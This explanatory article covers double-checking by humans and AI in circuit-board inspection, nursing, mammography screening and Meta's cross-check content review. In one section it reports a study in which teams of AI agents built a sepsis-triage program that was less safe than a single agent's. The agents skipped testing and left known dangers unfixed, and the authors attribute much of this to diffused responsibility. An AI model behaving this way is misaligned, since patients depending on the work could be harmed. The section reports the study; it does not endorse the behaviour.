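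An organisation that monitors its reviewers by logging clicks or minutes per case would have missed the difference between the two groups. Counting the planted errors each reviewer caught would have revealed it.

The evidence for the difference is fairly weak, because it rests on five defects per person and the published test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.07 on an ordinary two-sided test, just short of significance. The explanation is uncertain too. Participants in the robot group had gone through 240 boards without finding a missed defect, which could have dulled their attention even if they felt no less responsible. An earlier experiment, in which people packed gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot, found no loafing in the number of bags they filled or the mistakes they made.

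The robot was also useful, despite its effect on its human partners. On the last 80 boards, the robot and a human partner would together have found about 22.3 of the 24 defects, or 93%, assuming that the human left the correct marks in place. People working alone found about 80% of defects over the whole experiment. Adding a human to the robot helped, but if the human had stayed as alert as someone working alone, the team would have found 97% and missed about half as many defects.

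### Separate and joint checks

If knowing a colleague's answer weakens a second check, people should do better when they check separately. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, with 198 participants who worked in pairs for 32 minutes to spot misrouted trains. *Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in Novel Task Performance* describes a similar simulation, in which trains with odd or even numbers run along tracks labelled "odd" or "even", and the operator can switch a train to another line.

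Pairs who checked independently identified misrouted trains more accurately than pairs who checked together. Participants were more accurate when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyse a situation. Interruptions made no difference. The advantage of checking independently supports the reasoning behind blind verification in fingerprint laboratories. However, the comparison was between two kinds of pair, so it does not show how much either kind improves on one person.

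Hospitals have used double-checks for decades, and many require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient. The evidence that this works is weak. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, cite a 2020 review that found only three good studies. One linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, and another found no link. The third reported only how often nurses carried out the checks.

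*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that directly compared checks by one nurse with checks by two. The study counted 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The second check prevented 29% of errors, or about one error for every 1,160 doses, and the researchers doubted that this mattered clinically. How much it matters surely depends on the drug, since one wrong dose of chemotherapy can kill.

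The hospital studies may be weak evidence about independent checking, because nurses rarely do it. In an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues, included in Zhao and colleagues' review, nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In nearly all the others, the second nurse already knew the first one's answer, as when a colleague holds up a syringe and says, "Five milligrams, yes?" These "primed" checks did not significantly reduce errors, so a hospital could follow its two-person rule almost every time and get almost no protection from it.

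*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* shows how double-checks fail under pressure. Observers recorded 29 errors in ordering or preparing a drug that staff could still have caught at the double-check, but staff caught none of them. In 14 of the 29 cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not recognise the mistake.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* is more favourable. It found that double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk that a patient missed a dose. But the study only observed existing practice, and nurses who have time to double-check may also have more time to remember the dose. Zhao and colleagues find that nurses skip checks when they are busy or interrupted, when no second nurse is available, or when they consider the risk low. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's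 preparation. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving independent double-checks for higher-risk situations and providing the staff to do them properly.

### AI agents as second checkers

A short-staffed organisation might use an AI system as the second reviewer. Software does not get tired or lose interest after 240 faultless circuit boards, but it can still leave a problem for others to deal with, according to a study of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out a task on their own). *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared how safe the results were when single agents and teams did the same work. All the agents ran on Claude models from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work.

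One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if no one else was treated. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying under the cost limit.

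A single agent usually favoured safety more than a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on only one task, would not have shown how a team would behave on the other task.

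Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group assumes a problem is someone else's to solve. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix a danger when they saw one. Controlling for whether a team had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it removed 84% of the gap.

That figure probably overstates how well they have identified the cause. Another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour from the transcripts, and it already had each program's outcome. Trying to fix a dangerous program is also so close to producing a safer one that it would predict the result whatever the reason for the attempt. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

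In some teams, each programmer needed approval from a dedicated review agent, a fellow programmer or the manager before finishing a piece of work. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

Teams did best when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Teams with both usually came close to a single agent's level of safety. A safety lead alone helped less consistently. The lead's role somewhat resembles that of partners in the human experiments, who worked harder once they expected to answer for their own results, but the lead could also correct what it found.

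This study is only indirect evidence about an AI second checker, because its agents mostly divided a job between them, whereas redundant reviewers examine the same output. It does suggest that such a checker should see the complete decision and the evidence behind it, and have clear authority to stop the decision. An AI reviewer that sees only one part may be right to approve that part but miss a danger in the whole.

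The study also does not establish how often two AI reviewers would make the same mistake. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, just as the two computers on the Ariane 5 rocket ran the same software. An organisation that uses a copy of a model to check that model's decisions should expect correlated errors until tests on cases with known answers show otherwise.

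## Breast-cancer screening with two readers, or one reader and AI

Many European countries invite women for regular mammograms (breast X-rays) and have two trained readers examine each one. Hospitals later learn which women had cancer, so researchers can measure the second reader's contribution much more precisely than they can for face matches or fingerprints. Some programmes now use AI for part of the reading. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, an AI program selected which mammograms a second radiologist would also read.

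### Why two people read each mammogram

Cancer is rare among women who attend screening; readers at 43 English centres found it in about one in 116 (0.86%). A missed cancer may grow until the next mammogram, which in England is three years later, though some women develop symptoms sooner. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between screenings an interval cancer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

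A false positive also does harm. The programme recalls a healthy woman for more images and sometimes a biopsy, and meanwhile she may fear that she has cancer. Most recalled women are healthy; in one Dutch region, about four in five were.

European guidelines recommend double reading mainly because it catches more cancers. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* notes that the United States still relies on a single reader. In double reading, one reader's suspicion is enough to keep a case open, since missing a cancer is usually worse than re-examining a healthy woman. The EU's rule for face matches is nearly the reverse, because it requires both reviewers to confirm a match.

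### From first reading to recall

In England, each reader examines at least 5,000 mammograms a year. The first reader looks at a woman's images and records whether to recall her. The second reader then looks at the same images, and at some centres can see the first reader's decision. If neither finds anything suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Of 46 English centres in a large study, 13 gave these cases to a third reader and 33 to a group of two or more. Some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall, to limit recalls.

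The Dutch programme in the region mentioned above had no arbitration. If either radiologist wanted a recall, the woman went to hospital for more tests.

### What the second reader adds

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader, who did not know the first reader's opinion, recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. The other 530 were false positives, about 6.5 for each extra cancer found.

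Arbitration can reduce both kinds of error, as the majority of three did in the face example. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women in England. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them, and the two readers together flagged 6.19%, but after arbitration the programme recalled only 4.08%. The second reader found 627 cancers that the first had missed, about 9% of the total, and the whole procedure still recalled about 6,000 fewer healthy women than the first reader alone would have. In the Danish study *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader found 63.7% of cancers and double reading with arbitration found 73.9%, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed at about 98%.

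The Dutch data also give a rough estimate of how independent two radiologists are. Counting interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 866 cancers among these women within about two years. The first reader had missed 250 of them, and the second caught 82 of those, or 33%. If the second reader was as good as the first, she would find about 71% of all cancers, so the two tended to miss the same ones. The formula for correlated errors gives a ρ of about 0.54.

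Part of that correlation arises because some of these cancers were not visible on the mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs at the previous screening. If only a quarter of the Dutch interval cancers count as real misses, the second reader caught 64% of the first reader's misses, and ρ falls to about 0.2. Two radiologists therefore err fairly independently on the cancers a reader could reasonably be expected to find.

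The cancers that only the second reader finds tend to be less dangerous. In the English data they were smaller, of lower grade and less likely to have spread to the lymph nodes. About 31% were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not yet spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22% of the other cancers. Finding these early may save lives, but some would never have caused harm, and detecting those is overdiagnosis. So counting the extra cancers probably overstates the benefit of the second reader.

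### Hiding the first reader's opinion

English centres choose whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. If the reading is blind, the software shows the second reader only the word "Entered". *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and open reading among about 1.1 million women.

When the first reader wanted a recall, second readers who could not see that decision disagreed 38.6% of the time, and those who could see it disagreed 33.0% of the time. If visibility caused this difference, about 2,200 women at the centres where second readers could see the decision missed an arbitration that might have cleared them. When the first reader had found nothing, second readers made almost the same decisions whether or not they could see that. A colleague's decision to recall seems to have influenced second readers more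 than a "normal" verdict did, perhaps because most mammograms are normal and a "normal" verdict tells the second reader little.

After arbitration, centres with blind reading recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% against 4.16%) and found about the same share of cancers. Some of the difference in recall was due to differences between centres, since first readers, who had no earlier opinion to see, also recalled fewer women at the blind centres. But the pattern was similar at six centres that used both methods, which makes it more likely that blind reading had a real effect.

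Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch comparison without arbitration, in which blind double reading found 83% of cancers and open reading 76%. Blind reading also led to more biopsies in women without cancer. This is hard to reconcile with the English result, because it suggests that seeing a "normal" verdict discourages the second reader from recalling the woman. The decision rule may explain the difference, since an English reader who doubts a colleague's verdict only sends the case to arbitration, whereas a Dutch reader sends the woman to hospital.

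### The MASAI trial

Many countries have too few radiologists, and double reading uses a lot of their time on healthy women. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could help them use this time better. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI.

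In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program's settings should have put about a tenth of women at each score, but only 7.2% received a 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, though radiologists were told to read the images without them first. In both groups, the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, and difficult cases went to a meeting of two radiologists.

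Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

| Outcome | Two radiologists, no AI | One or two radiologists with AI |
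|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| False positives | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and about as many false positives. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial met its main aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not much worse, but it did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

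The seven-point difference in sensitivity could understate or overstate AI's advantage. Two random groups of nearly equal size should contain about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, including interval cancers. Many of the 65 extra cancers probably had counterparts in the control group that were still undiagnosed when follow-up ended. If those were dangerous, standard reading missed more than its 73.8% sensitivity suggests, and AI's real advantage is larger than seven points. If the extra cancers would never have caused harm, finding them was overdiagnosis. Without them, the AI group's sensitivity would be about 77%, only three points better than standard reading.

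The types of cancer found give some reason for optimism. Of the 76 extra cancers at screening, 53 were invasive, and the lowest grade of in situ cancer did not become more common. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade. The next round of screening should help show whether AI found dangerous cancers early, because if it did, fewer of them should turn up later in the group screened with AI.

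### Where the second radiologist still looked

MASAI tested a form of targeted redundancy in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram and the AI score determined whether a second radiologist read it too. In Lång and colleagues' interim results, from the first 80,000 women in the trial, cancers were unevenly distributed among the scores.

| AI score | Mammograms | Radiologists | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
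|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

If a second radiologist had also read the 36,815 mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and had found 9% of the cancers there, as second readers did in England, she would have found three or four more cancers, about one per 10,000 readings. Second readers in England, who read every mammogram, found about one extra cancer per 1,300 readings. By this estimate, a second reading of the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 would have found roughly an eighth as many extra cancers per reading as second reading did in England.

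The radiologists were also essential for avoiding false positives. The program flagged 1.2% of mammograms as "extra high risk", and radiologists had instructions to recall the women flagged this way unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9%. If the clinic had recalled every woman the program scored 10, it would have recalled about 3,800 women instead of 1,110.

The trial cannot show which part of the procedure led to the extra cancers being found, because the AI both determined the number of readers and showed them a score and marks. The trial compared this procedure with open double reading, which may be weaker than blind double reading. All the mammograms were read at one Swedish unit, mostly by experienced radiologists, with one make of X-ray machine and one AI program. Less experienced readers elsewhere might rely on the AI differently.

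### Replacing one reader, or both

Another option is to replace the second reader with AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial led by Karin Dembrower, two radiologists and an AI program assessed the same women's mammograms, and the radiologists did not know the AI's result. This let the researchers compare what different combinations would have found. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (uncertainty range from no gain to 9% more). AI alone found 2% fewer (from 7% fewer to 4% more). AuntMinnie reports that replacing one radiologist also reduced false positives. Even for "AI alone", radiologists discussed the cases that the AI flagged before recalling anyone.

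AI can also assist both radiologists, which keeps the human redundancy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the PRAIM study of 463,094 women in the German programme, which requires two independent readers. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, at a similar recall rate. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports this result and one from Denmark, where detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and readers' workload fell by a third. Neither study was a randomised trial, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gains.

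A more radical option is to let AI clear low-risk mammograms without human review. In MASAI's interim results, doing this for scores 1 to 7 would have saved another 30,464 readings, two thirds of those that remained. It would also have missed up to six cancers that radiologists found, or 2.5% of the total. Some health services might accept that trade-off, perhaps withdrawing human review in stages, but two other problems remain.

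Radiologists know things that the image does not show. About a quarter of the recalls among women who scored 1 to 9 were due to symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. A programme that let AI clear mammograms would need another way to act on those reports. A software update can also change which women the program clears. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. That update was an improvement, but a bad one could affect every woman in a programme before anyone noticed.

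Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they lack staff, and Norway and Australia are running randomised trials, according to ScienceBlog. In November 2026 England launched EDITH, a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It will test whether software can replace the second human reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026).

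### When the AI is wrong

These trials measured average results, and the AI was usually right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues studied what happens when it is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next, and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

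| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. A second radiologist who saw the same suggestion would be a weak safeguard. Suppose two very experienced radiologists rate a mammogram separately, and their errors are linked only by the AI's suggestion. Both would be wrong about 3% of the time when the suggestion is right and about 30% of the time when it is wrong. For two inexperienced radiologists, the second figure is 64%.

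The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in ordinary screening. The suggestions were staged, and 30% of those in the main set were wrong. Radiologists who met that many errors at work might soon learn to distrust the system. The very experienced group had only five members. Choosing the exact rating is also harder than deciding whether to recall someone, so some wrong ratings might have led to the right decision. A small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that false AI findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not change how often very experienced ones called a scan unremarkable.

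Dratsch suggests several safeguards in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Programs could display a confidence level with their results, and hospitals could teach radiologists how the system reaches those results and make them feel accountable for their own decisions. Another safeguard is MASAI's rule that radiologists read each mammogram before turning on the AI's marks, which gives them a chance to form their own view of the image, although they already know the AI's score.

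### Does an AI make different mistakes?

An AI program learns from a large number of images and doesn't share a radiologist's training or fatigue, so it might seem more independent than a second radiologist. The Norwegian study gives some support for this, because the AI gave its top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which the programme's readers had missed. But on this scale roughly a tenth of all women get the top score, and nearly all of them are healthy, so a radiologist would still have to recognise which of these women had cancer.

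ScreenTrustCAD is a fairer comparison, but it does not show that AI is more independent of the first reader than a second radiologist is. One radiologist plus AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists, but AI alone found almost as many as two radiologists. A reader that good would add more than a second radiologist even if its misses overlapped just as much with the first reader's.

A rough calculation suggests that the AI's misses overlap with a radiologist's about as much as a second radiologist's do. Suppose two radiologists together find 74% of all cancers, and one alone finds 90% as many as the two, close to the figures in the Danish, Dutch and English data. The correlation between the two radiologists' misses is then about 0.67. Under the same assumptions, ScreenTrustCAD's results give a correlation of about 0.66 between a radiologist's misses and the AI's. The trial's margin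 of uncertainty allows anything from about 0.5 to 0.8 for the radiologist and AI, so the AI could be somewhat more or less independent than a second radiologist. Both correlations are high partly because they include cancers that no reader could have seen.

Radiologists judge less independently of the AI once they see its verdict. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists double-read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and then read them again six weeks later with AI. The second radiologist never saw the first one's opinion. Without AI, double reading found 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. With AI, it found 75% and cleared 86%. The AI alone flagged 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women, so the radiologists' results moved towards the AI's on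 both measures.

With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed before, but missed 39 they had previously found. Both readers changed their minds in the same direction. Of the 174 verdicts they changed after seeing the AI's output, 168 went from suspicious to normal, and 57 of those were cancers. The radiologists did not see each other's verdicts, but they were no longer independent because the same output influenced both.

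In exchange, 71 fewer healthy women were recalled. That could be a reasonable trade in real screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer. The study's unusual mix of patients also made its radiologists recall far more women than they normally would, which gave the AI more opportunities to change their minds.

Lång and colleagues wanted the AI to influence the radiologists in MASAI. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and overlook fewer cancers when it was high. This influence can reduce total errors even as the remaining ones become more correlated, provided the AI is right much more often than it is wrong. MASAI's results suggest that it was. But if a programme's aim is for radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes, it should have them record a verdict before they see the score, or show the score only at arbitration.

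Low scores may also make radiologists more likely to miss a cancer. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms an hour would need about 100 hours to find one cancer among those scored 1 to 7. In the laboratory, people who checked after a nearly perfect partner became worse at noticing the few errors the partner had missed, and a radiologist who sees a low score is in a similar position.

### Staff shortages, skills and responsibility

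The strongest practical argument for AI is the shortage of readers. In MASAI's interim results, the AI group needed 36,886 fewer readings, which Lång and colleagues estimate would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work. But the Royal College of Radiologists says in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that the EDITH trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. According to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026), Ireland is considering AI partly because it lacks radiographers, the staff who take the images, but a program that only reads mammograms cannot do their work.

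Screening programmes could also train more radiographers to read mammograms. DOTmed reports on a study of the English programme in which trained radiographers performed as well as radiologists in key areas of double reading. This would keep a human second reader, but it would not help where radiographers are also scarce. Saving money is a weaker argument for AI than saving time. Coolen and colleagues note that a Dutch screening examination cost €66 in 2014, less than a tenth of which went to the radiologists who read it.

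Critics also worry about deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill that people no longer practise. Radiologists who always have AI may become worse at reading without it, and then be unable to catch its errors. The MASAI trial could not test this properly, because its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, and so continued to read without AI about half the time. The increase in cancer detection was larger in the full trial than in the interim results. Hernström and colleagues think this may be because the radiologists learned to work better with AI and came to trust it more, but Lång and colleagues warn that such trust could turn into over-reliance. To help radiologists keep their skills, a programme could keep some sessions free of AI, as MASAI did, though it would save less time.

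In MASAI, only readers with more than two years' experience could read alone, so a programme that drops most second readings still needs a way for new radiologists to gain that experience.

Lång and colleagues write that leaving the final decision to a radiologist is a practical way to meet existing medical and legal requirements, while using AI alone raises unresolved ethical and legal questions. But the radiologist may still miss the AI's mistakes, as the Dratsch experiment showed. She may also start to recall women she believes are healthy, because if she overrules a high score and the woman turns out to have cancer, the score is on record. MASAI's radiologists did not seem to do this much, since they dismissed most of the highest-risk warnings, but they were working in a trial, and a few lawsuits could change how radiologists behave.

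## Content removal at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used extra reviewers mainly to prevent false positives, the removal of posts that break none of its rules. Breast-screening programmes, by contrast, use a second reader mainly to catch cancers that the first one missed. For years Meta guaranteed extra review only to selected accounts, many belonging to politicians, celebrities and business partners. In 2025 it announced more review for ordinary users too. But it also loosened its rules and began using language models to do reviewers' work, so it is hard to tell how much the extra review achieved.

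### Half a million mistakes a day

In early 2022 Meta tried to enforce its content rules about 100 million times a day, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published that December. The Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, pointed out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram in those three months, or about 570,000 a day across both platforms.

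Meta also describes these mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Like the Australian police's error rate per face scanned, that figure is little help in judging how far to trust a removal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the first half of 2026.

Overall precision can be high even when precision on sensitive subjects is much lower. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company removes hundreds of millions of pieces of spam from Facebook each quarter, but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 350 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million posts for violence and incitement with 60% precision. Overall precision is still about 91%, but 3.2 million posts have been wrongly removed for violence and incitement, some of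 them perhaps written by journalists.

Meta estimates precision by having people label a sample of removed posts. Two people may label the same post, with a third to break ties, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). This can catch one labeller's mistake, but not an error that all three make because they learned the same guidelines. When Meta changed its reviewer training and workflows in 2025, its estimates of how much nudity and violence people saw rose, largely because reviewers labelled the samples differently.

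### From a flag to a removal

Software or a user flags a post, and software or a reviewer judges that it breaks a rule. The system then looks for a "technical correction", which exempts a particular account from a particular rule. Meta applied about a thousand of these a day in 2022. If no correction applies, the system checks whether the post qualifies for cross-check, Meta's programme of extra human review. Most posts do not, so Meta removes them or covers them with a warning screen.

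Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the user can then appeal, unless the case raises extreme safety concerns, and that Meta restores posts if it finds that it removed them by mistake. A user who loses an appeal can take an eligible case to the Oversight Board.

### How cross-check worked

Meta built cross-check to prevent what it calls over-enforcement, according to its *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). Meta asked the Oversight Board for guidance after the Wall Street Journal published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Her disclosures showed that the programme covered millions of accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

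By 2022, one of cross-check's two parts guaranteed extra review for every flagged post from accounts on Meta's lists. The lists covered governments and politicians, news organisations, businesses and advertisers, people involved in major world events, and accounts that Meta had often wrongly penalised. A listed account's post could go through five reviews.

| Review | Who carried it out | What happened if they found a violation |
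|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software or an ordinary reviewer | The post stayed up and went to review 2 |
| 2 | Regional team with local language skills | The post stayed up and went to review 3 |
| 3 | Early Response Team, with more policy expertise | Meta could remove the post or escalate it |
| 4 | The same team with policy, legal and communications staff | Meta could remove the post or escalate it |
| 5 | Senior leadership | Meta could remove the post |

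If any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up. At the error rates in the face example, two independent human reviews would let through 1% of the mistaken removals and leave up about 10% of the violating posts. Adding two more such reviews would prevent very few additional mistakes, reducing the share let through to 0.01%, but would nearly double the share of violating posts left up, to about 19%.

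The reviews were not independent, however. The Early Response Team lacked regional and language expertise and relied on the regional team for translations and context. If the regional team mistook a joke for a threat, its translation could easily mislead the next reviewer. The Early Response Team also saw only posts that the regional team had already judged to be violations.

The other part of cross-check could apply to any user's posts. An algorithm called the cross-check ranker chose flagged posts for further review, based on factors such as the topic, the expected audience and the probability that the flag was a mistake. Reviewers cleared about 80% of the posts they examined in early 2022, and about 70% that spring. If about one in ten removals is wrong, as in Meta's later figures, random checks would find mistakes in only about 10% of cases, so the ranker seems to have been good at choosing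 which posts needed a second reviewer.

But the regional teams reviewed posts from listed accounts first, and often ran out of time for the posts the ranker had selected. If nobody reviewed one of these posts within two to four days, Meta carried out the original penalty. If the unreviewed posts resembled the reviewed ones, most of those penalties were wrong.

For listed accounts, reviewers cleared 30% to 90% of posts, depending on the period. Meta treated this "overturn rate", which measures how often later reviewers disagreed with the first decision but not who was right, as its measure of success. The Early Response Team could also excuse a violation because the post was newsworthy, so in some reversals the first decision had correctly found a violation. Meta did not give the Board any data on whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

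### What happened while posts waited

Posts remained fully visible during the extra reviews. Decisions for listed accounts took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 days for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta told the Board that it considered the slowest cases less serious. But it also said that most people see a post soon after it is published, so most of a violating post's audience had usually seen it before Meta removed it.

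The footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of a woman without her consent. It stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views, according to an internal review reported by the Guardian. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. The normal penalty was to disable the account, but Meta only removed the content. An extra reviewer could have added almost nothing, because the violation was clear from the start.

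### Who deserves a second look

Meta defends cross-check by pointing to people whose posts its systems tend to misclassify, such as reporters in conflict zones who mention banned organisations, or breast-cancer patients who post pictures after surgery. It also argues that users want to see what their leaders say. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, told the Board that a system like cross-check is valuable and arguably necessary to supplement automated review, but that Meta should be far more open about it.

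Meta's choice of accounts fits this defence poorly. One factor was how senior an executive would have to deal with the fallout from a mistake. Businesses could qualify by bringing in a certain amount of revenue. A dedicated team ensured that eligible government officials were listed, but Meta had no comprehensive way to find the journalists and human-rights defenders who needed protection. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the posts in the list-based review. The Board concluded that the programme served business concerns more directly than human rights.

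A large audience is also a weaker argument for cross-check than it seems, because it makes both kinds of error more harmful. When Meta wrongly removes a post by a head of government, millions of people lose the chance to read it. But if the post incites violence, leaving it up exposes millions of people to it. A large audience therefore justifies a faster and more careful review, but not leaving the post up by default.

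Listed users also got reviewers with more authority. Only specialised teams could apply rules that depend on context or grant exceptions such as newsworthiness, and only about 0.01% of flagged content reached them through cross-check. Adding an ordinary reviewer for everyone else would not have removed this difference, because ordinary reviewers had to apply the stricter version of the rules.

Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022) argues that the Board's opinion faults Meta for design choices also found in the Board's own structure.

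### The Board's recommendations and Meta's response

The Board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to separate accounts that matter for human rights from those that matter for business, and to stop protecting business accounts that often break the rules. It also wanted Meta to hide or remove potentially severe violations while they await review, hire enough reviewers to avoid a backlog, and publish error rates and delays.

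Meta agreed to adopt 11 of these recommendations in full and 15 in part, said it would study one, and rejected five. It promised to clear the backlog and said it already removed some extremely severe content before the extra review. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly, arguing that this would make them targets for abuse. It also refused to report how many views violating posts receive while they await review, the figure outsiders would most need to judge how much harm the delays cause.

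The Board had also asked that at least two employees from different teams approve each new account on the lists. Meta rejected this as too expensive and offered yearly audits and quality checks instead. The trade is reasonable if the audits work, because a mistaken entry does limited damage in a few months, although it can protect every violating post the account publishes in that time.

A later Oversight Board document records that Meta cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half and cleared its cross-check backlogs. Meta also set up a standard process for its human-rights staff, who work with outside organisations, to nominate accounts. According to Meta's progress report, the company began to expand cross-check in late 2024 and moved regional staff to the final layer of review, which should make that review less dependent on translation by others. But the regional staff then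 had no time to look for new accounts that needed protection, and Meta said it would not disclose how many accounts had joined the lists.

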